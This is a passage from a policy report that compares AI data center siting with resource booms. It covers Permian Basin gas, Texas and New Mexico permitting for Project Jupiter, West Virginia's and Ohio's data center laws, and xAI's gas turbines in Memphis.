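Bitcoin mining is an even closer comparison. Miners earn bitcoins by running specialized computers day and night to process transactions. They need little from a town except electricity and an internet connection.

Plattsburgh, a small city in upstate New York, had long had a fixed quota of very cheap hydropower for its residents. After cryptocurrency miners moved in, the city used up its quota in the winter of 2017–18 and had to buy extra electricity at market prices. Everybody's bills went up, and in March 2018 the city stopped accepting new cryptocurrency mines for 18 months.

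Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse estimated in *When Cryptomining Comes to Town* (2023) that cryptomining cost households and small businesses in upstate New York well over $200 million a year in higher electricity bills. The extra tax that local governments collected from miners offset only a small part of that cost. Because miners might choose places where electricity prices were about to change anyway, the researchers used changes in the price of bitcoin to isolate the effect of mining. A higher bitcoin price makes miners use more electricity but has little to do with local business conditions.

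The same study also covered China, where the government fixed electricity prices. Because bills could not rise, power became scarce instead, and wages and investment suffered in cities where mines opened.

Kazakhstan went through something similar on a national scale. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners moved their machines across the border, where coal power was cheap. By August, Kazakhstan had about 18% of the world's mining capacity. The machines had arrived within months, much faster than power plants can be built. Electricity demand grew much faster than usual, parts of the country had power cuts, and the grid operator began rationing electricity to miners. It cut them off in January 2022, and the government raised their taxes.

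Miners are much more sensitive to the price of electricity than AI companies are. Electricity is one of a miner's largest costs, so a high enough price will drive many miners away. At the rates in the earlier example, an AI data center spends only about 5% of its revenue on electricity. If a host puts AI companies and households on the same grid and simply lets the price rise, the households will probably cut back first.

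### How far a data center resembles an oil field

The biggest difference is who can collect a resource rent. A 100 MW site running all year on small gas turbines might burn about 8.8 million MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas. At an illustrative $3 per MMBtu, that gas would cost about $26 million. If the state and local landowners together received a quarter of this in taxes and royalties, they would get about $6.6 million a year, or about 0.6% of the $1.1 billion a year that such a site would earn at Thomas's rate.

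Some of that $6.6 million isn't a gain either, because the gas might have found another buyer. More of it is a gain if the gas is associated gas with no pipeline, since the producer might otherwise have burned it off at the well. Even then, the host collects only a rent on gas, while the much larger income from AI goes to the owners of the chips and models. A host can get more of that income only through taxes, ownership or a price for power well above cost.

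This should also weaken Dutch disease. A country's currency rises when foreign money comes in and people spend it there. A developer that spends billions on imported chips may bring very little foreign money into the local economy, even when the announced investment is enormous. Construction is the main exception, because a large project can raise electricians' wages and rents in a small town, and then most of the workers leave.

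Data centers are likely to put lasting pressure on other users of electricity, competing with factories for power in roughly the way an oil boom competes with them for workers. Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), and in 2022 the grid operator there froze new projects except those that could generate their own power. Behind-the-meter gas generation can protect other customers from competition for power, at least until the site connects to the grid, but they still have to compete with the site for gas and turbines.

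Oil towns go bust when wells run dry or prices fall. A data center site could go bust because its chips become obsolete within a few years. If the owner doesn't replace them, the buildings and power plant remain, but most of the site's value is gone. A county that taxes the equipment could quickly lose much of its revenue and might still have to pay for roads and schools it built during the boom. Van de Graaf warns that AI could repeat the boom-and-bust cycles of earlier commodity races, and reports that the highest published forecast of data centers' electricity demand in 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest. A county therefore can't be certain of twenty years of revenue from such a site.

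Oil money seems to help authoritarian rulers stay in power because large amounts of it go to the government. An ordinary foreign-owned data center pays its host too little to have this effect, particularly if the host has waived most of the center's taxes. A state that owns a large share of the site, or of the AI company using it, could earn much more. But a Gulf monarchy already has oil income, so a data center would have to be extremely profitable to change how much the government depends on its citizens' taxes.

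Competition to capture the benefits may carry over best to data centers. Officials decide who gets scarce grid connections, fast permits and tax exemptions, so people will lobby for them and some will offer bribes, even where no oil or gas is produced. Mehlum's model implies the most trouble where projects are very large relative to the economy and officials can make deals in private. On this evidence, Texas should be in much less danger of an economy-wide resource curse than a small country with one dominant power company, but a Texas county could still make a bad deal.

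So a typical host can expect busy construction years, a modest lasting gain in jobs and taxes, and disputes over electricity if the site uses the public grid. These predictions are less certain than the findings on oil, because no study has yet followed gigawatt-scale AI sites through a full boom and bust. Some hosts can do better, mainly by charging enough for power and making the developer pay for whatever the site needs. The studies of plant subsidies discussed later give a better idea of whether they will.

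### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the resource curse to AI in a different way in their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that if AI can do most work, companies and governments will earn their income from AI and no longer need people's labor or taxes. Much like rulers who live off oil, these companies and governments would then have less reason to invest in people or listen to them.

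This claim is about whoever receives the income from AI, wherever the chips are. It could be true of the United States, where many of the owners are, and false of a country that only rents out land and sells gas. It also relies on the link between government revenue and democracy, which has better support than the claim that resource wealth slows growth. But the evidence comes from oil states, and countries that had strong democratic institutions before they became rich from oil, such as Norway, have remained democratic. We can't learn from the history of oil whether those institutions would survive if most citizens also lost their economic bargaining power, because oil never replaced most workers.

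## The Permian Basin: the same gas under Texas and New Mexico rules

The Permian Basin, the most productive oil region in the United States, lies under both West Texas and southeastern New Mexico. The geology is much the same on both sides of the state line, but the landowners, tax laws and permit procedures differ. Developers plan to run AI data centers on gas in both states, so the region offers a rough test of how much a host government's institutions matter. Texas regulators have approved some gas plants within weeks. In New Mexico, a $165 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle still had no air permit and no gas pipeline in November 2026. State officials, a federal agency and the developers all contributed to that delay.

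### Why Permian gas is so cheap

Gas production in the Permian has grown more than tenfold since 2009, mainly because of associated gas from oil wells, according to Global LNG Hub's *Waha gas prices hit record negative levels amid permian takeaway constraints* (2026). Pipelines haven't kept up. Producers have an extensive network for moving oil but much less capacity for gas, which leaves a local surplus (Fortune, 2026).

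The local gas price is set at Waha, a trading hub in West Texas where several pipelines meet. When those pipelines are full, producers have to pay someone to take their gas, and the price falls below zero. They accept the loss because they earn more from the oil (EnergyNow, 2026). A decade ago many of them could burn off unwanted gas at the well, but environmental rules have since become stricter.

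The daily average gas price at Waha first fell below zero in 2019. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2026) counted 49 negative days in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 53 in 2026 by April, when the national benchmark price was about $2.70 per MMBtu. In March 2026 gas at Waha averaged about −$3.70, and some sold for as little as −$9.75. The price turned positive in June after a record 90 consecutive negative days, according to EnergyNow's *US Natgas Prices at Waha Turn Positive for First Time Since February* (2026).

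Even prices like these don't change a data center's finances much. A 100 MW site that burned gas at the rate in the earlier example and bought all of it at the March average would have been paid about $2.7 million that month to take its fuel, or about 3% of a month's revenue at Thomas's rate.

The shortage of pipelines that makes the gas cheap is also a problem for data centers. Jason Jennaro, whose company helps industrial developers find land, told The Texas Tribune in 2025 that the Permian was at a major disadvantage to two other gas regions, the Eagle Ford and Haynesville shales, which have more power lines and better fiber-optic connections. The gas surplus may not last. In its *Waha delivered cash price forecast*, Energy Aspects expected three pipeline projects due in the second half of 2026 to ease it. A developer planning a site for twenty years can count on having gas nearby, but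 can't rely on negative prices.

### Gas plants in Texas

GW Ranch in Pecos County is the largest of the Texas projects. Pacifico Energy, an infrastructure company, plans to build 7.65 GW of gas generation there for data centers that would not rely on the public grid. That is more than a third of the power that the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's data can together draw today. In early 2026 the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) gave GW Ranch what its developers call the country's largest air pollution permit, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants*. The permit allows the site to release more than 12,000 tons of regulated pollutants and up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

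At full output, GW Ranch would burn 1 to 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 4 to 7% of what the Permian produced in 2025. Gabriel Collins, the Rice University researcher who made this estimate, expects developers to build such projects about 100 MW at a time over several years, and some will never reach their permitted size.

Chevron is planning its first power plant, also in West Texas, with the investment firm Engine No. 1. The plant would supply Microsoft and could grow to 5 GW. An oil company has an extra reason to build a power plant here because it can turn gas it struggles to ship into electricity it can sell nearby.

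OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, east of the basin, is much further along and already one of the largest AI data centers in the world. It gets most of its power from the grid and has an air permit for about 360 MW of gas turbines, mainly for backup.

When TCEQ reviews an air permit application, it checks whether the plant will have suitable pollution controls and whether its predicted emissions would break federal health standards in the surrounding air. It doesn't consider whether Texas needs the plant or what the data center will do with the electricity.

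These checks can be quick. Griffin Bird, who tracks gas plants for the nonprofit Environmental Integrity Project, says in the Route Fifty article that many data center power projects of up to 500 MW have received permits within a month. One company applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. TCEQ approved them on January 14.

Neighbors can object to a permit, but TCEQ can deny them a hearing. Residents of Blue, a small town east of Austin, asked for a formal hearing on a 1.2 GW gas plant near a large Bitcoin mine. TCEQ denied the request and issued the permit at a public meeting in October 2025. A spokesperson for the residents said the agency had spent 45 seconds on their request.

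### Senate Bill 6 and the powers of Texas counties

Texas has been stricter about grid connections. Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to customers that want to draw 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection and disclose any backup generators. They must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, which helps planners because a developer may ask for power in several places and build in only one.

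The law also lets the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, cut off these large customers in an emergency. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility disconnect them when the grid is so short of power that homes would otherwise face blackouts. When an emergency is looming, ERCOT can also tell large customers to switch to backup generators or use less power.

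This gives Texas control over a data center's electricity, but only to protect the grid. SB 6 doesn't allow officials to disconnect a site because they object to the models a company is training there. The disconnection rule also doesn't apply to a site that never connects to the grid, such as GW Ranch. Abilene's first buildings were connected before the 2026 cutoff, so the rule probably doesn't cover them.

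The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the main changes in 2026 came from SB 6 taking effect and from agencies. The Public Utility Commission worked on the detailed rules the law requires. ERCOT began moving from studying large customers' connection requests one at a time to studying them in batches, because a connection that looks safe alone may not be safe alongside ten others.

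Counties have much less power. Texas counties can do only what state law allows, and for most of them that doesn't include zoning. In early 2026, commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, considered a temporary ban on new data centers but voted it down after a state senator warned them that they had no authority to impose one. A Texas county can waive some of a developer's property taxes for up to ten years. Because it can also refuse, it has a little leverage over a developer that cares about taxes, but it usually can't stop the project.

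### Project Jupiter

The main New Mexico project, Project Jupiter, is in Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, a short drive from El Paso and well west of the oil fields. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI projects that the site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2028, about five times as much as Abilene has now.

In September 2025 the county commissioners voted 4 to 1 to issue up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the project. The bonds are mainly a way to reduce taxes, and the county isn't borrowing the money or promising to repay it. The county formally takes ownership of the property and leases it back to the developers, which exempts the property from property tax for 30 years. In return, the developers agreed to pay the county $360 million over that period, an average of $12 million a year.

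The state government had already made the site's power plans easier. House Bill 93, a 2025 law mostly about modernizing the grid, also covers microgrids, which are small private electricity networks. It lets large microgrids run on gas without meeting the renewable energy targets that apply to the state's utilities before 2045. Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham supported the project, and the state later agreed to spend over $3 million on training 95 of the project's new employees, according to *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* (D'Ammassa, 2026).

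New Mexico was therefore eager to host the project at first. It had given up most of its property tax revenue from the site and loosened its energy rules before the project had an air permit. The resistance came later, from officials who had taken no part in those decisions.

### Who refused the pipeline

Project Jupiter's original plan called for nearly 3,000 MW of gas generation, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the project. To supply the gas, a subsidiary of the Texas company Energy Transfer proposed a pipeline almost 18 miles long that would cost about $60 million. It would connect to an existing interstate pipeline and could deliver 400,000 MMBtu a day.

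Most of the route crosses federal land, but 0.63 miles of it is on state trust land, which New Mexico uses to earn money for schools, universities and hospitals. On March 20, 2026, the State Land Office refused to let the company use the trust land. KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) reports that Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected commissioner of public lands, decided the pipeline was not in the trust's best interest. Her staff told the company to find another route.

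Energy Transfer asked her to reconsider, and on July 14 she refused again. New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026) gives her reasons, including the data center's greenhouse gas emissions, its expected demand for water, and how little the pipeline offered the institutions that the trust supports. The last reason is the closest to her job as a trustee. A short strip of pipeline pays the trust little, even when it serves a project worth billions. Her office has earned over $15 billion for those institutions since 2019, much of it from oil and gas, so she had no general objection to fossil fuels on state land.

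She may also have had political reasons, since she was running for lieutenant governor at the time and the project was unpopular with many voters. An Oracle spokesperson disputed her account of the project's effects in *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (Bowling, 2026). The spokesperson said the cooling and power systems would use less water in an average year than nine households do, and that the company would spend $50 million on the county's water system.

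The refusal may not be final, because the federal government has more authority over this pipeline than New Mexico does. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves interstate gas pipelines, and a company with its approval can take the land it needs if the owner won't sell (Federal Register, 2022). Richard Glick, then a FERC commissioner, argued in *Commissioner Richard Glick Statement* that Congress had never clearly extended this power to state land. But in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* that companies can use it against states. If FERC approves the pipeline, Energy Transfer could probably go to court to take the 0.63 miles.

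Other federal officials have helped the project. The Interior Department authorized the pipeline to cross 16 miles of federal land after a 14-day environmental review under emergency procedures, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*.

FERC, however, has slowed the pipeline down. Energy Transfer's subsidiary first applied under a fast procedure for routine projects. In April FERC's staff objected because the application lacked a finding from the state's historic preservation office about the effect on historic sites. The company never supplied the finding, so the pipeline had to go through a full review. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) scheduled the assessment for September and set a December 3 deadline for other agencies to decide on their own federal permits.

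The company had hoped to finish the pipeline by August 2026 but came to expect a delay until 2027, according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*. The land commissioner probably contributed to this delay, but the missing document would have slowed the project even if she had agreed to everything. In October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also challenged FERC's review because it left out the data center's pollution. He argued that the pipeline's only purpose is to supply the data center.

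### A year of permits and lawsuits

The developers first applied for a separate air permit to run two gas power plants. News From The States reports that the New Mexico Environment Department received more than 7,000 comments, and that its head ordered a public hearing and postponed the decision from April to July. The developers then applied again with fuel cells in place of the gas plants. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026) reports that the new design could still emit more greenhouse gases each year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined.

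In August the New Mexico Supreme Court suspended the permit case and stopped the project from using an emergency well for construction water (Willis 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). The court unanimously lifted the suspension on September 17 (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*), and the project also regained access to the water.

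The developers had spent the summer asking for an earlier hearing. By November they had joined the state in asking for a later one (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*), while finished buildings stood without power. The Carnegie estimate of $543 million for a 100 MW site implies that delaying just 1 GW by a year would cost more than $5 billion, about 90 times the price of the pipeline.

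### What each state could refuse, demand and learn

| | Texas | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Land for gas pipelines | Most land is private, and no state agency approves routes within Texas | The land commissioner can refuse to lease trust land, but federal approval may override her |
| Air permit | The agency approved many mid-sized plants within a month | The agency ordered a hearing and had not decided by November 2026 |
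| Electricity | The grid operator can disconnect large new customers in an emergency | A private microgrid avoids the utilities' renewable energy targets until 2045 |
| County government | Can offer tax breaks but usually can't zone | Had to approve the bonds for the developer to get its tax break |

The air permits are the best comparison because both states apply the same federal air quality standards. The states differed mostly in how they treated the public. After thousands of people commented, New Mexico delayed its decision so it could hear from them. Texas regulators turned away the neighbors in Blue. A hearing gives opponents time to hire experts and find mistakes, and it makes the developer wait, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a stricter permit.

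New Mexico had the most leverage before September 2025, when the developers still wanted its tax break. The county used some of that leverage to get the $360 million in payments. Afterwards, state officials could still delay the project, but delay was a crude way to influence it. The land commissioner could refuse a pipeline, but she had no authority to trade the use of state land for cleaner power or a share of the profits from AI. She could only lease the land for a small sum relative to the project's value.

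SB 6 requires large grid customers in Texas to disclose their backup generators and competing requests, while New Mexico's hearing process made more of the project's pollution data public. But the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, complained in Buffalo's Fire that large parts of the first applications were redacted. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) later reported that state staff had noticed that some pollution estimates doubled in new modeling of the fuel cells. None of these disclosures covers the chips or the AI models, so officials in both states would know far more about a site's exhaust than about what its computers were doing.

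### How the states save their oil and gas money

New Mexico depends much more on oil and gas than Texas does. The industry provides over a third of the money in New Mexico's main budget, while taxes on oil and gas production bring in only about a tenth of Texas's tax revenue. Both states save some of the income. Texas puts part of its production taxes into a rainy day fund, which holds more than $20 billion. Royalties from state land also go into large endowments for schools and universities.

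New Mexico's permanent funds hold more than $60 billion, or about $28,000 per resident, several times what Texas has saved per person, even counting its endowments. The largest fund pays out a fixed percentage of its five-year average value, so a sudden fall in oil prices affects schools only gradually. This rule is a sensible response to the volatility that van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found so harmful.

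Data centers could add to these savings by giving unwanted gas a buyer. Texas taxes gas at 7.5% of its market value, so it earns nothing from gas that producers pay to get rid of. If GW Ranch bought 1.5 billion cubic feet a day of this gas at $2 per MMBtu, Texas would collect about $85 million a year at the full tax rate. The state would gain less if producers could have sold the gas elsewhere, which will become more likely as new pipelines open.

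New Mexico might not get even that from Project Jupiter. The interstate pipeline that would supply it can carry gas from either state, and New Mexico collects no production tax or royalties on gas from Texas wells. The state could end up with the project's emissions while Texas collects the tax on its gas. A property tax on the buildings and chips would have raised money wherever the gas came from, but the county has waived it for 30 years.

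### Why the comparison is weak

Abilene and Project Jupiter have the same chip owner and the same user, but only Abilene is running. Timing and power supply could explain this, not just the difference between Texas and New Mexico rules. Construction at Abilene started in 2024, more than a year before Doña Ana County approved the bonds, and Abilene could use the public grid. Project Jupiter needed a new pipeline and changed its power plant halfway through the permit process.

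Project Jupiter isn't clearly late by industry standards. The Carnegie researchers estimated 18 months for new sites with their own power, and in November 2026 the project was about 14 months past the county's vote. The site could still start in roughly the expected time if the pipeline opens early in 2027, but its schedule will look much worse if the pipeline takes until the end of that year.

The Texas evidence has the opposite weakness. GW Ranch got its air permit quickly, but a permit doesn't guarantee that the plant will be built, and the turbine shortage affects Texas too. To know how much the rules matter, we would need to follow many projects of similar size in both states, including abandoned ones. Part of the difference may also come from who owns the land. A pipeline in West Texas can often cross private ranches whose owners want the money, while one in southern New Mexico probably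 needs a government's permission, so a Texas land commissioner who shared Garcia Richard's views would have had fewer chances to refuse.

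## West Virginia and Ohio: states that limit local control

Texas counties had little power over data centers to begin with. Counties and cities in West Virginia had more, but in 2025 the state legislature took most of it away to attract developers. Ohio went less far: it shortened the approval process for power plants at data centers, but a city can still use its zoning rules to keep out the data center itself. Both states have plenty of gas from the Marcellus and Utica shales, and both compete for projects with Pennsylvania, which has more gas.

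### West Virginia's House Bill 2014

West Virginia's coal production has fallen by more than a third since 2008, and Governor Patrick Morrisey hopes data centers will become new customers for the state's coal and gas. The Inter-Mountain (2025) quotes him arguing that China will win the technological race unless the United States produces much more power from coal and gas. His bill reached the House of Delegates on the last day for introducing legislation, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

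West Virginia's House Bill 2014 covers data centers and microgrids. A data center counts as "high impact" if its computing equipment can draw at least 90 MW and it started operating in July 2025 or later. The operator notifies the state, and the secretary of commerce has 14 days to certify the site. Under West Virginia Code §5B-2-21a, the definition is the only test for certification, so the secretary can't turn down a data center because it would be too loud or too close to a school.

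The secretary has more discretion over microgrids. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Certified Microgrid Development Program*, a district can cover up to 2,250 acres and must have a "significant and positive economic impact" on the state. At most 10% of its electricity can leave the district. The state's utility regulator has no authority over a microgrid's rates, customers' complaints, or whether the microgrid is needed. In return, the law bars utilities from charging their other customers for a microgrid's equipment.

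The most unusual clauses in the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* limit local government. They exempt certified projects from county and city rules on zoning, noise, lighting, views and land use. Local officials can't require building permits or licenses. Developers still have to follow the State Building Code, but the inspectors who would normally check compliance can't inspect the site. Developers also have to pay local taxes, service fees and the full cost of their water and sewer connections.

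The same law requires the Commerce Department to help these projects and to appoint a "Data Economy Liaison" who speeds up their permits. The department therefore has little independence when it certifies projects, because it is also responsible for attracting them.

Much of what the department learns stays secret. A microgrid developer submits a confidential letter that includes the proposed location, the investment, and the amount and type of generation. A data center operator can exempt information from public records requests by marking it as confidential business information. Nick Preservati, director of the state's Office of Energy, argued in the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *WV lawmakers approve changes to microgrid, data center rules* that disclosure would put companies at a competitive disadvantage. That argument is reasonable while a developer is still buying land, since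 rivals could bid up the price, but it is much weaker once the developer owns the site.

Secrecy has also kept local officials uninformed. The president of the Berkeley County Commission said he learned of a major project there only days before the governor announced it, according to *Empty promises* (Coyne, 2026).

### Who gets the property tax

House Bill 2014 also changed who gets the property tax on a large data center. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code Chapter 11 Article 6N* divides up only the tax from regular levies, which are the ordinary property taxes, on the value that a data center adds. Local bodies still receive the money from their excess levies, which voters approve separately, often for schools, and from their bond levies, which repay local borrowing.

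Suppose a data center adds $1 billion to a county's assessed value. At illustrative rates of 1.3% for regular levies and 1.1% for excess and bond levies, the owner would pay $24 million a year:

| Recipient | Share of regular-levy tax | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| State fund for cutting income tax | 50% | $6.5 million |
| Host county | 30% | $3.9 million |
| All 55 counties, by population | 10% | $1.3 million |
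| State economic development grants | 5% | $0.65 million |
| State electric grid fund | 5% | $0.65 million |
| Local bodies with excess or bond levies | Not divided | $11 million |

Local bodies would get $14.9 million, or 62% of the total. Without any excess or bond levies, the host county would get $3.9 million out of $13 million, plus a small share of the money for all counties.

The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia’s New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025) objects that the state will take most of the property tax. This is true of the regular levies but not necessarily of the whole tax bill. For two projects in Berkeley and Putnam counties, the West Virginia Treasury's *Treasurer Pack Releases Data Center Impact Report* estimates that county commissions and schools would receive $64.5 million a year and the income tax fund $27.9 million.

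The formula can make a large amount of data center revenue depend on a school levy election. Before Mason County voted on its excess levy in November 2026, the state treasurer warned that about $90 million a year was at stake, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Mason County Schools excess levy election now has annual $90 million consequence*. Voters renewed the levy.

One clause protects local revenue by barring counties from replacing a data center's property tax with a negotiated payment, so none can make a deal like Doña Ana County's for Project Jupiter. But the state already gives data centers a large tax break. Schulz, a reporter for West Virginia Public Broadcasting, notes that property such as servers is valued for tax purposes at only 5% of its original cost. At that rate, $10 billion of servers would be valued at $500 million. West Virginia assesses property at 60% of its value, in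 this case $300 million, which would raise about $7 million a year at the tax rates in the example.

### The Monarch Compute Campus

Monarch is a data center under construction in Mason County, on the Ohio River. The British cloud company Nscale bought the project in March 2026 and signed a letter of intent, which is not a final contract, to supply Microsoft with 1.35 GW of computing capacity. That is slightly more than Colossus 2 had at the end of November. The campus could cover up to 2,250 acres, according to Nscale (2026). This is also the legal maximum for a microgrid district.

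Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus* describes a site with no connection to the public grid. It would run on about 2 GW of Caterpillar gas engines, with batteries to handle sudden changes in demand. Estimated opening dates range from January 2027 to early 2028, and the developers hope to reach 8 GW by 2031.

The first phase needs 864 engines, and their exhaust is the main environmental concern. The state's preliminary review found that they could emit about 619 tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, including 299 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Federal law classifies a plant as a major source if it could emit 25 tons of such pollutants a year. The review also found that the plant could meet the applicable air quality requirements.

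Meadows (2026), in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, objects to the Sierra Club's use of these figures to rank Monarch among the country's most polluting data centers. The plant hasn't opened, and the figures describe potential emissions. Actual emissions may well be lower, but a regulator has to consider what a permit would allow, and residents won't know how much lower they are unless someone measures them. Meadows, who supports data centers, also wants the state to explain how it will check.

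Mason County can't do the checking itself or tell Nscale where to build. Rick Handley, president of the county commission, likes the company's donations and job training but said developers "can put them where they want to" (Johnson, 2026, *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*). The effects also reach neighboring Putnam County, where a couple who spent three years building an off-grid home face a gas pipeline across their land to supply Monarch (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*).

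A citizens' group appealed an earlier air permit for the Mason County project, and the appeal was still pending in March 2026. Roger Hanshaw, the Speaker of the House of Delegates, was one of the lawyers defending the permit. Less than a week after joining the case, he voted against stricter rules for data centers. Chris Anders, a Republican delegate who wanted those rules, told Coyne that this might not be illegal or even unethical but looked "really, really bad from the outside."

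### Failed amendments and unfinished lawsuits

Opponents tried to change the law in early 2026, when the House considered the Commerce Department's rules for certifying projects. Anders and another Republican, Henry Dillon, proposed a 500-foot buffer around each site, public reporting and limits on water use. The House rejected their amendment 87 to 6, then passed the rules 74 to 17, according to the West Virginia House of Delegates' *Authorizing the Department of Commerce to promulgate a legislative rule* (2026). The Senate added a request for information about water sources, but developers don't necessarily have to provide it and the public can't see it.

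Supporters of the law said no developer would come to West Virginia under the stricter rules. Developers value speed so much that a long local zoning fight could cost them more than most tax breaks would save. It is harder to tell how many projects House Bill 2014 brought to the state. Monarch's original developer announced a data center in Mason County in 2023, almost two years before the law, although that plan was for a smaller, hydrogen-powered site.

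Morrisey took a softer tone with opponents in August 2026, when he released a 20-year plan that promised to involve local communities, but key parts of the plan have no legal force. *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new plan* (Aton, 2026) describes how the plan also promotes the income tax cuts that data centers would help pay for. These cuts may appeal to taxpayers across the state, but people who live beside a site get no larger a cut than everyone else, even though they have to live with the noise.

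Putnam County's commissioners responded in September with a resolution asking developers to pay for their utilities, protect water supplies, and limit light and noise. The commissioners can't enforce those requests against a certified project.

Residents have done no better in court so far. In Tucker County, they are fighting a gas plant and data center complex that could cover 10,000 acres between two tourist towns. They argue that the state's air permit underestimates the pollution, and they challenged redactions in the application. In August 2026 an appeals court dismissed both cases without deciding whether the permit was sound. Coyne (2026) explains in *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups’ challenges to Fundamental Data permit* that the main appeal belonged in the state supreme court, where the residents could still take it. The developer hasn't applied for certification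 because it considers the project "conceptual," though it already has the air permit.

A federal judge had dismissed another case in June, over a project in Mingo County, because residents sued before the government had approved the federal permits (Bloomberg Law's *Federal Agencies Escape Lawsuit Over West Virginia Power Plant* (2026)).

Residents of Warwood, a neighborhood of Wheeling, brought the most direct challenge to House Bill 2014 when they sued in July to stop a data center at an old foundry. They argue that the law is unconstitutional, and the attorney general joined the case to defend it, according to The Intelligencer's *Attorney General Intervenes in Suit Against Warwood Data Center Project* (2026). In October the developer asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge refused to give the residents more time to gather evidence and called their claims of harm speculative (The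 Intelligencer's *Silicon Foundation Moves to Dismiss Lawsuit Over Data Center Project* (2026)). Harm is hard to prove before a data center is built, especially when the developer can keep its plans confidential. A court may be reluctant to close a site worth billions by the time the harm is obvious.

Many of these residents say they would accept a data center if they had some influence over it. Amy Margolies, a member of the Tucker County group, told Coyne that they want economic growth and "a seat at the table." A public hearing before certification would meet part of that demand, and with a firm deadline it needn't delay a project by more than a few weeks.

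### Ohio's House Bill 15 and the New Albany plants

Ohio's House Bill 15, also from 2025, is mostly about the electricity market. For example, it ended customer-funded subsidies for two old coal plants. The bill also makes it easier for a large company to generate its own power and gives the Ohio Power Siting Board 45 days to act on some on-site plants.

The board already had authority over the approval of power plants of 50 MW or more, and cities and counties can't require their own permits for a plant it has approved. It holds a public hearing near the site in ordinary cases, but its accelerated procedure doesn't require one. Under the board's long-standing rules for accelerated cases, a developer has to publish a newspaper notice and send the application to local officials. Residents then have ten days to comment or ask to join the case, which leaves them very little time to find an engineer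 who can read an emissions study. If the board hasn't acted by its deadline for a decision, the application is approved automatically unless the board has suspended it for good cause.

A 2021 Ohio law lets counties ban large wind and solar farms from their unincorporated areas, but counties have no similar power over gas plants.

New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, has several of the on-site plants. In 2023 the local utility stopped accepting new data center connections in central Ohio because its transmission lines were running out of capacity, so developers turned to gas. The pipeline company Williams planned two 200 MW plants there for Meta, with a mix of small turbines and piston engines. EdgeConneX, a data center company, planned a 120 MW plant for its own site. Both companies applied before House Bill 15 took effect in August 2025, so their applications don't show how well the 45-day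 limit works.

Ohio also competes for data centers through its tax code. Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026) puts the cost of the state's sales tax exemption for them at almost $1.6 billion in 2025. The true loss is smaller if some of them would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, but nobody knows how many.

### Homer City, Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania also has a very large gas project for data centers, although its townships have generally kept their zoning powers. In April 2025, developers announced plans to build 4.5 GW of gas generation at Homer City, on the site of what was once the state's largest coal plant. They did not name a tenant for the data center, but this is less risky than it would be at Monarch because the old plant's transmission lines can carry unsold electricity to the public grid. The project will use large, efficient turbines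 of the kind utilities buy, and its developers ordered them before the backlog grew to its current length. Old power lines and nearby gas made Homer City attractive, and Pennsylvania could offer both without overriding local government.

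## Memphis and Southaven: regulating xAI's gas turbines

By Thomas's count, the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 sites in Memphis had 1,498 MW of working gas turbines between them in mid-2026. The two sites have most of the on-site gas power now running at US data centers. Memphis isn't in a gas field, so pipelines bring the gas, and trucks delivered dozens of the turbines. The company that built both sites, xAI, is now called SpaceXAI, though court papers still use the old name. SpaceX bought it in early 2026.

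For two years xAI and its neighbors have disagreed about whether trailer-mounted gas turbines need an air permit. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected the company's main argument that they don't. By then xAI had been running turbines in Mississippi without permits for about a year.

### Four months in Memphis

In June 2024 xAI began bringing mobile gas generators to its first Memphis site instead of waiting for power from the grid. The site's first chips were running by early September, about four months after work there began. Mobile equipment makes this speed possible. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days.

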